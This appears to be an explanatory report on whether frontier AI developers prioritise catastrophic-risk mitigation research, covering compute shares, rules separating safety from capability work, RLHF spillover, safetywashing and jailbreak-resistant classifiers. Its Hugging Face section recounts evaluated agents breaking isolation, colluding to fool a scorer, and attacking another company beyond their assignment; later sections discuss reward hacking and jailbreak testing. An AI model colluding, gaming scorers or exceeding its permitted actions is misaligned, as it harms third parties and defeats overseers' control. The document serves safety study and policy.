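# Research on mitigating catastrophic AI failure as a priority for AI developers

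## What would it mean for AI developers to make mitigation research a priority?

Research on mitigating catastrophic AI failure is technical work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing mass harm or escaping human control, or to limit the damage if they do. Much of it takes place inside the companies that build those systems, because they have the computers, specialists and unreleased models it requires. These companies also compete to build and sell stronger models. Making mitigation research a priority would mean putting it ahead of other work when both need the same resources.

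### The companies and the failures

Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, covers five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the state's 2025 law counts a company as a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and as a "large" one if its yearly revenue is also above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies.

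Catastrophic AI failure means mass harm or a lasting loss of human control, whether caused by a model's own behaviour or by people misusing it. Definitions differ on how much harm counts as "mass". California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things listed in Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*: it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or it evades the control of its developer or user. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) concerns far greater harm, the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent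 and drastic loss of its potential. This difference in scale matters for any argument about priority, because a person might think that a disaster at California's threshold deserves a company's steady attention but that only one on Bostrom's scale would justify slowing an industry.

Failures of this size can result from misuse, misalignment or accident. In misuse, a person with bad intentions uses a powerful tool. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers in 2022 reversed the objective of a system for designing medicines so that it sought toxic molecules. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as any unintended and harmful behaviour that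 results from a badly specified objective, a careless training process or some other implementation error. By that definition, misalignment is a kind of accident. Hendrycks and colleagues treat rogue AI systems separately and use "accident" for organisational failures, such as letting a dangerous model leak. They also count competition between companies and between nations as a separate source of risk, because it pushes developers to deploy systems before making them safe.

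### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, while OpenAI was running them through a cybersecurity evaluation. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, an independent research organisation, and a colleague from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The test's designers had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks, and they began to cooperate on ways to fool the automated scorer. Roughly 700 joined the attack, although their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as outside their assignment.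 An early report, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said the agents aimed to steal solutions, whereas METR concluded that they mainly sought to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators based that conclusion on a great deal of material, but they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

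The episode hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. California's law names unsupervised cyberattacks, but the harm from this one fell far below the law's threshold. The case for taking it seriously rests on what the same behaviour would do in stronger systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, based on a rival's accident. There is firmer evidence that the episode was not isolated. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and Amodei concedes that similar, less severe ones happened at Anthropic.

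### Mitigations and the research behind them

A mitigation is a technical measure that makes a catastrophic failure less likely or less severe. Developers build some mitigations into the model through training. Others, called safeguards, are placed around a model once it is in use, such as a classifier that blocks requests for help with a weapon. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. It measures risk but does not itself lower it, and in the Hugging Face case the harm arose during an evaluation.

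Safety research is research meant to develop mitigations, or to find out whether they are needed and whether they work. METR's investigation counts as safety research although it fixed nothing, because a developer that misunderstands why its agents misbehaved will probably build the wrong fix. Capability research makes models able to do more, or to do the same things more efficiently. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two, and some work clearly does both.

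### Three uses of compute

These activities compete most directly for compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its median estimates for December 2025 range from about 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to about 1.74 million at OpenAI, with wide margins of error. Compute is scarce and expensive. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, based on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share offering, that compute was the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion. Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors and may put their own needs first.

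The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a developer's compute into three uses. Some of it serves customers, as models answer questions and write code for people who pay. Some goes to capability research and some to safety research. If x, s and i are the shares of capability research, safety research and customers, then

x + s + i = 1,

and any increase in s must come out of x or i. The constraint is trivial as algebra, but it rules out a good deal of loose talk about priorities. Anthropic itself describes its compute, in a passage that Gan quotes, as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The pool may be less fungible in practice: the same filing warns that the company could find itself holding infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

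In Gan's scenario, a hypothetical developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. If the developer doubles the safety share to 10 percent by taking compute from customers, they lose a ninth of their compute, and every new capability still arrives on its original date. If the compute comes from capability research instead, that research loses a tenth of its compute. Progress from any given level of capability then slows by about 5 percent, if research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in one of Gan's illustrations. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level arrives, but it also lengthens the time spent at each level, and a model can do harm every month it is in use. Two companies that both double their safety share might therefore run quite different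 risks, depending on where they take the compute from.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also treats pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability growth, as a way to reallocate resources. It proposes that when AI systems automate AI research enough to create severe risk, developers should have incentives to move compute and talent out of that activity. Those resources could go towards customers and new applications, or towards making the automation safer, though only the work on safety would be mitigation research.

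A developer that says it is spending more on safety than ever may well be right, but this is little evidence of priority unless it also reports safety's share of the total. The total stock of compute is growing very fast; Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If a company growing at that rate multiplied its safety compute by ten in two years, safety's share would still fall by about two fifths.

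### Staff, models and time

Compute alone produces little safety research. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which is small compared with a quarterly bill in the billions. It also required three people able to interpret the evidence, six days on OpenAI's premises, and help from OpenAI employees, who collected data and answered questions during what METR called an unusually busy period. Few people have such skills, which are also useful in capability research.

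The investigators also needed access that only OpenAI could grant. Some of the agents ran on an internal model that the public could not use, and the central evidence was more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning. Safety research on the strongest models therefore needs the cooperation of their owners. It also requires that such models exist, a point Amodei emphasizes. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to act coherently or to deceive, and studying their alignment would have been like doing human psychology with bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from current models. This argument suits a company that builds frontier models, so it deserves some scrutiny, though that is not a reason to reject it. It applies most strongly to research on how capable models behave,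 and less to work such as securing the computers that hold them.

Making mitigation research a priority also means allowing time for it before release. A safety team may have the people, the chips and the model, and still learn of a dangerous tendency only after the product has shipped. Amodei defines pacing partly as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators having time to confirm that they have done so. During that time, a competitor may release first. A company could therefore give safety research a generous share of compute and still give it low priority by keeping its launch dates fixed.

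### Where the idea came from

The idea of favouring protective technology over dangerous technology is older than today's AI industry. Bostrom named it differential technological development. He argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed that they try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

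The principle recommends that an AI developer move effort from capability research to safety research, and Gan presents the choice of compute shares as a quantitative form of it. But the principle does not settle the matter, because one must first decide whether advanced AI is a technology to promote or to slow. Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other threats, such as those from nanotechnology.

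In 2002 there was little for an engineer to do about any of this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* changed that in 2016 by turning a general worry into a list of experiments that researchers could start at once. Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, deliberately set aside scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought could lead to needlessly speculative discussion. They illustrated their problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

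- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it must learn to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, although its owners can check its choices only now and then.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
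- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Ten years later, hundreds of agents tried to trick a scorer into marking impossible tasks as passed, a large-scale version of the robot blinding itself. The list predicted this type of failure well but did not solve it, and critics have asked whether it framed the problems too narrowly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the definitions with real-world cases to show difficulties that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

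### What people disagree about

One dispute is over what counts as mitigation. An inspector may be able to see how many chips a company runs, and even whether they are training a model or serving customers. Gan points out that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. A company under pressure to show a large share of safety research would be tempted to label too much of its work as safety.

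People also disagree about how much mitigation research is enough. The best-known targets use different units. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had then secured, and a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets. Some people think no share will be enough unless development also slows or stops. Others doubt that catastrophic risk deserves so much weight compared with the good that AI does now. Still others, such as the Institute for Progress, would shift resources only once particular activities cross a threshold of danger.

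People also disagree about whether companies will do the work unprompted. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to AI risks, and he commits the company to admitting embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access) without waiting for others to do so. Yet he also warns of a commercial race to the bottom, wants governments to require rival companies to take the same step, and makes limits on the pace of progress conditional on coordination across the industry. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, is more skeptical. It finds that the companies' published safety frameworks have "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to decide. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks in 2026, as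 legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the law partly prompted them.

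## Which technical work counts as mitigation, and which is capability work?

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, describes a hypothetical developer that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for research with little effect on capability, and most of the rest to serve customers. If the developer relabelled one sixteenth of its capability research as safety research, its reported safety share of compute would double without any change to its experiments. Such labels have begun to matter in practice because Anthropic now publishes a snapshot of how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to have outside evaluators monitor the figures.

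### Where mitigations act

Several things usually have to go wrong before an AI model causes a catastrophe. The model must acquire a dangerous ability or goal during training. Then someone must get harmful help from it, or it must act harmfully on its own. Finally, the outside world must fail to contain the damage. A mitigation can target any of these steps.

Developers can change the model itself during training, through alignment training or data filtering. Alignment training rewards a model for behaving as its developer intends, for instance by having people compare pairs of answers and training the model towards the kind they prefer. This changes whether the model will use its knowledge, but does not remove that knowledge. Data filtering tries to keep the model from learning hazardous material, such as laboratory methods for making a virus more transmissible, by removing it from the training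 text. It does not address the model's goals.

Once people are using a model, the developer relies on safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and monitors that watch what an agent does and can stop it. Much of the research at this stage consists of developers attacking their own safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to find at least as many as the hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the resulting automated attacker, which the company compared with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September, and declares the goal met in October. Although the attacker doesn't block requests itself,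 it is safety research because it helps Anthropic repair the classifiers that do.

These measures stay in force only if the developer's own security holds. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run it without any classifier and train away its refusals. Developers can limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights, so that copying them takes long enough for staff to notice. Security also has to contain the models themselves. A stronger barrier might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face regardless of the agents' goals.

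The last class of mitigation makes society more resilient, so that an attack that gets past the developer does less harm. Examples include faster repair of software and better detection of new diseases. Thinking Machines, which publishes the weights of its models, offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for work in this area, among others. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) presents the hypothesis that developers can train a model to become much better at defensive skills, such as detecting intrusions and hardening systems, while it barely improves at breaking in. Bostrom had earlier proposed speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology, and this hypothesis applies his idea to the skills of a single model. Such work can be both mitigation and capability research, because a model that becomes better at defending networks has become more capable.

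Another way to divide the field is by type of failure, as Amodei does in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while the risk of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can look inside it, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Holding a model back is more a decision than a research task, although research may supply the reason.

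*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and drew on research agendas from governments, universities and developers. It divides research into three classes: development (building trustworthy systems), assessment (measuring their risks) and control (monitoring and intervening after deployment). Development corresponds roughly to the mitigations in training, and control to those around a deployed model. There is no separate class for a developer's security or society's resilience. A further edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has contributors from the British, Japanese and South Korean government AI safety institutes and from the Shanghai AI Lab.

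*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), from a project at MIT, has the broadest list. It extracted 831 mitigations from published documents and placed 815 of them (98 percent) in its taxonomy. Only one of the taxonomy's four main categories covers technical and security measures. The other three cover governance, operations and accountability to outsiders. The percentage is high partly because the researchers adjusted the taxonomy whenever a mitigation did not fit. More importantly, none of these schemes was built to separate safety research from capability research, so a project can fit any of them and still make models more capable.

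### Evaluation and interpretability

An evaluation lowers risk only when a developer acts on the result, for instance by delaying a release or strengthening its classifiers. This is why the Singapore classes treat assessment separately, and why a developer can report many tests without reporting much mitigation.

Tests can also help capability research. A hard test of hacking skill shows a developer where its agents are weak, and the developer can then train them on similar tasks. Publishing a description of a test may also help. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, examined whether GPT-4 could act autonomously, and OpenAI described the work in a document that accompanied the model. Some people in the safety community suspected that this description inspired AutoGPT, an early program for turning language models into agents. Other programmers were building similar tools anyway, so if the description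 sped up their development at all, it was probably by a matter of weeks.

Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, might help researchers detect goals or knowledge that a model's answers do not reveal. But for years much of the work aimed at a general understanding of neural networks, which can also help people build better ones. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now picks problems that it considers critical to advanced AI going well and measures its progress on them empirically. This makes it easier to say what the research is supposed to mitigate, but the work still overlaps with capability research, since a method that finds out why a model gives wrong answers is useful whether or not those answers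 are dangerous.

### Two rules for drawing the line

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that researchers have no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field. It argues that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Most people who call their work safety research probably have something like this in mind. But aims are a poor basis for counting safety work, because an auditor can't easily inspect them and a sincere researcher may still find something that makes models much more capable.

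Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, start from the other end. They want a definition of capability work that a law or a voluntary agreement could use to limit the compute that companies spend on improving AI. They set three requirements:

- A substantial cut in the compute for "capabilities activities" must substantially slow AI progress.
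- This must remain true even if companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the label.
- The definition must be simple enough to apply that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even where they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does would satisfy all three requirements. They prefer a more complicated rule because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because it lets them give outsiders access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their scheme therefore excludes several kinds of work from the capability total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". These have to be narrow to meet the second requirement, since if a safety purpose were enough for an exemption, companies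 would soon claim one for every project. If the two exemptions prove too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield suggest removing them, which would bring safety research under the limit too.

They think the boundaries are too fuzzy for the scheme to track which activities really improve capabilities. They would much rather count harmless work as capability work than exempt work that speeds up AI. It hardly matters how the scheme classifies activities that use very little compute.

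This preference is easiest to justify under a fixed limit. If the rule wrongly counts a safety project, the company loses no more than the resources that project uses, because it can either shrink the project or give up an equal amount of something else. If the rule wrongly exempts a method that improves models, the company can keep moving compute into that method until the limit stops working. Companies will look for such exemptions, so even a small one can eventually do a lot of damage.

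But a definition designed to restrain capability research is a poor measure of mitigation, because it sorts work by how much it speeds up AI rather than by whether it prevents catastrophes. Suppose a company promises to spend a third of its research budget on safety and counts the spending under this kind of rule. It might get no credit for an excellent method of alignment training, because the method also makes its models more useful. It could still get full credit for an exempt project that reduces no risk.

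Dean and Larsen published their own rule on the same day in November 2026. Larsen had commented on a draft of the other proposal, so the two are not independent. They define "capabilities" compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also benefits safety. Their central examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models to support these. They also count customer conversations that the company later trains on.

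Taken literally, this is stricter than a scheme with an exemption for narrow safety work, because hardly any research on a frontier model is certain to have no effect on capabilities. Dean and Larsen are less strict elsewhere. They define non-capability research as research with "minimal" capability effects, and they count a company's internal use of models as safety work if its effects are not "significant". A project with a very small effect could therefore be classed as either capability or non-capability research. They acknowledge that it is hard to give a crisp definition, and think the exact wording matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains out of exempt compute. On that reading, the two proposals have much the same aim, though they would still treat some projects differently.

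### Six projects under both rules

The table applies both rules to six projects, reading "any positive effect" literally.

| Project | Exemption for narrow safety work | Any positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | Not capability | Not capability |
| Training on human feedback | Capability | Capability |
| Filtering of dangerous data | Not capability, if it removes only hazardous text | Capability |
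| Interpretability of a frontier model | Not capability, if the findings stay out of training | Capability, if it produces any useful insight |
| Dangerous-capability test | Not capability | Not capability, unless the results guide training |
| Fix for reward hacking | Capability | Capability |

Only two of these twelve verdicts are based directly on a published list. Dean and Larsen name data filtering as a central capability activity, and they put classifiers that check for misuse in a separate category. The other ten are inferences from the stated rules, and neither pair of authors has endorsed them.

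The two rules classify filtering and interpretability differently. When Dean and Larsen list filtering, they may well mean the ordinary kind, in which a developer discards poor text so that the model learns more from the rest. Removing virology methods has no such benefit and might even make the model slightly weaker. Both kinds of filtering can use the same software, so an auditor would have to look closely to tell them apart. A narrow exemption could cover only filters that the developer shows remove nothing but hazardous material, with doubtful cases counted as capability work. The classification matters little either way, because filtering takes little compute compared with the training run that follows, which counts as capability work under both rules.

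Interpretability matters more because research on the largest models can use a lot of compute. The literal rule creates an awkward incentive here, since a team would keep its exemption if it learned nothing useful to other engineers but lose it if it understood the model well enough to improve it. The narrower test of whether findings are used in training is easier to accept but harder to enforce, because researchers can share ideas in conversation, which computer logs don't record. Logging and auditing are problems for any such rule.

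The agreement over reward hacking is in some ways more troubling than the disagreements. A fix helps a coding model write programs that work rather than ones that merely pass the tests. Customers want that, so the fix improves capabilities. It also addresses the behaviour that led hundreds of agents to attack another company. In a second hypothetical breakdown by Dean and Larsen, with development slowed, capability work receives 20 percent of compute, down from 66 percent if one includes the customer conversations used for training. The fix would have to compete for that 20 percent. It might do well because it serves both purposes, but a developer in a hurry could just as easily use the compute to make its agents stronger.

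### Learning from human feedback, 2017 to 2022

Safety research can produce capability gains as a side effect, which is called capability spillover. The best-known case suggests that these gains can be very large. If they were small, counting so much safety research as capability work would be excessive.

In June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train agents on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices, on the assumption that

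P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores give each clip an even chance, and a lead of one point gives the better clip a 73 percent chance. The agent then trains on the scores, and people need to judge less than 1 percent of its interactions. With this method the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

From the start, the method addressed the problem of scalable oversight, which Amodei, a co-author, had helped set out a year earlier. It was also an economical way to get agents to solve complex tasks, and the paper presented it as one.

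Amodei wanted to go beyond simulated robots and use a language model good enough for people to discuss their values with it. According to the journalist Karen Hao, the first GPT was too limited for this, so Amodei and other safety researchers joined Alec Radford, who had worked on that model, in training larger ones, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The safety project was one of several reasons for building bigger models. In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI researchers used human feedback to train language models to continue texts in a chosen style and to write summaries.

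The commercial value of training models with human feedback became obvious in 2022. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the feedback stage took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. The method also had safety benefits, since InstructGPT was more truthful and somewhat less toxic than GPT-3. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used much the same method.

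Human feedback arguably taught GPT-3 very little and mainly made its existing knowledge usable, but this distinction matters little for the industry's pace, because companies invest in what customers can use. A better defence is Christiano's 2023 argument that the method had a modest effect on the pace of progress, since companies would have found another way to make language models useful. He also argued that a delay would have led people to underestimate the models, and so made later progress more abrupt. Critics within the safety community reply that ChatGPT set off the investment boom and that safety researchers at OpenAI brought it forward, perhaps by years. Both estimates are largely guesswork. The case does show that a project with a sincere safety aim can produce one of the most valuable capability methods of its time, which is a good reason not to classify research by its aims.

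### When capability progress looks like safety progress

Capability work can also look like mitigation, because making a model more capable can raise its safety scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how often this happens. They gave the name "safetywashing" to presenting capability improvements as safety advances.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination explained about 71 percent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings,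 and a negative one would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark. They repeated the comparison using each model's training compute instead of its capability score, where they could find or estimate it.

The benchmarks MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measured alignment in the sense of producing answers that people prefer. In MT-Bench, other language models grade a model's answers to 80 questions with follow-ups. In Chatbot Arena, users vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

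| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent, and the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. By this measure, the two alignment benchmarks were hard to distinguish from capability tests. However, the sample was small, with only 26 models. A rough calculation that treats them as independent gives a range of about 30 to 80 percent for the Chatbot Arena figure, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because several of the models were closely related.

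Ren and colleagues found that the correlation between MT-Bench and capability was still 64.2 percent among base models, which have not had the extra training that produces a chat model. Some of the best base models also beat many chat models. This suggests that capability alone could raise the score substantially, and it partly answers the objection that the correlation arises because companies with more compute also do more alignment training.

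The study also shows why arguments from first principles do little to settle whether safety work is also capability work. Some argue that alignment concerns how well people can direct a system, not how powerful it is. Others reply that people prefer intelligent answers, so training a model to please them trains it to be intelligent. Both arguments sound reasonable, but Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which safety benchmarks would be independent of capability. They recommended that future benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and warned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

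The finding concerns the scores of finished models and doesn't show which research produced them, so it doesn't prove that safety research improves capabilities. It does undermine the use of such scores as evidence of safety work, because a company could train a larger model, do no new safety research, and report an improvement in alignment.

The models in the study are now old, with Mixtral 8x22B and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 among the strongest. Its two alignment benchmarks tested conversation, whereas the agents of 2026 carry out long tasks with software tools. Ren and colleagues warned that if dangerous edge cases persisted as models became more capable, the alignment benchmarks of the time were failing to capture them, and later events support that warning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, knowing that this overstepped their assignment, were far more capable than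 anything in the 2024 sample. Newer attempts to draw the line, by Westover and Sheffield and by Dean and Larsen, classify what a company does with its computers and ignore how its models score. This at least prevents a company from claiming a safety share because it built a bigger model.

### Is overlap a defect?

Some overlap between mitigation and capability work may be welcome, because it gives developers a commercial reason to make their models safer. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a developer loses, or the extra money it spends, to make a model safer. Competitive pressure tempts developers to avoid methods with a high tax. If the tax is negative, as it largely was for human feedback, even developers with no interest in catastrophic risk will adopt the method. Wide adoption matters because a mitigation that only conscientious companies use does nothing about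 other companies' models, any one of which could cause a catastrophe.

The argument is weaker when applied to priorities. If a method is profitable, companies will develop it even if nobody asks them to put safety first. The work that needs protection inside a company brings in no revenue, such as a test that may delay a release or a classifier that sometimes blocks a paying customer's legitimate question. Commercial incentives also favor fixing the failures that customers notice. A coding agent that fakes its test results will quickly lose customers, but one that would misbehave only in rare and extreme circumstances may never lose any.

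Gan gives a further reason to care about the size of the spillover. In his simulations, a company that fixes its safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work loses little by committing early. The exception is when safety research also advances capability. To see roughly why, take his hypothetical company again, with 50 percent of its compute in capability research and 5 percent in safety research. Suppose that each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fraction b of a unit of capability research does. The compute that effectively drives capability is then

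x + b·s,

with x and s standing for the capability and safety shares as before. If b is one fifth, this starts at 51. Doubling the safety share at the expense of customers raises it to 52, so that progress speeds up by about 1 percent if it follows the square root of compute. Doubling it at the expense of capability research lowers it to 47 and slows progress by about 4 percent, compared with about 5 percent if there were no spillover. If b is one, taking the compute from capability research no longer slows progress at all, and taking it from customers speeds progress up by more than 4 percent.

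The fraction is invented, and the real one surely differs between projects. It should be close to zero for a misuse classifier. It may well have been greater than one for training on human feedback in 2022, when a small amount of extra training pleased users more than making the model a hundred times larger.

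## How well do the mitigations developed so far work?

Testing whether a mitigation works requires comparing models with and without it. The share of compute a developer gives to safety research doesn't show whether the research works. Researchers have made such comparisons for classifiers and data filtering, which guard mainly against misuse, and for a kind of training that targets misalignment. An accident at Google also showed how easily a developer can damage another safeguard, its ability to learn from what a model writes as it reasons.

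### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's method for building classifiers that guard a chatbot. The method starts from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the chatbot may discuss. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and the researchers create more by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them. They then train two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. If a new danger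 emerges, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

The main target is the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that an amateur who wants to make a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to many questions and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less useful to such a person.

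Researchers tested the classifiers on two different systems. In the first test, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions. Over more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. The second test was automated and used a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. The model alone refused 14 percent of the jailbreak attempts, and with the classifiers it refused more than 95 percent. This version raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. The reassuring result with human attackers therefore comes from the prototype, not from the version with the tolerable refusal rate.

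Nearly a quarter more compute is a heavy charge for a company whose largest operating expense is compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut it with three changes. First, a single classifier now judges the answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. Then they added a cheap first screen that passes only suspicious exchanges to the more accurate classifier. The screen can afford to be oversuspicious, since it refuses nobody by itself. Finally, they replaced the screen with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer, which costs almost nothing. For a suspicious exchange, the final score is

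0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score).

The combination beats either part alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Added compute (oldest = 100) | Serious breaches found | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer judged separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
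| With a cheap first screen | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| With a probe as the screen | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious breach here is an attack that got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

The saving in compute is the most solid result. The oldest system in the table adds about 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run a model, while the newest adds less than 1 percent. The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but in their own measurements the older design's rate had already fallen to 0.073 percent.

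The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the oldest system's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious breaches, and testers found one. If the two systems were equally robust and the attempts independent, a result this good would occur about 15 percent of the time. The guarded model, the questions and the prize rules also changed between tests. Results also depend a good deal on who is attacking. Expert attackers outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with a low-compute screen but no probe, though this took them substantial effort and automated tools.

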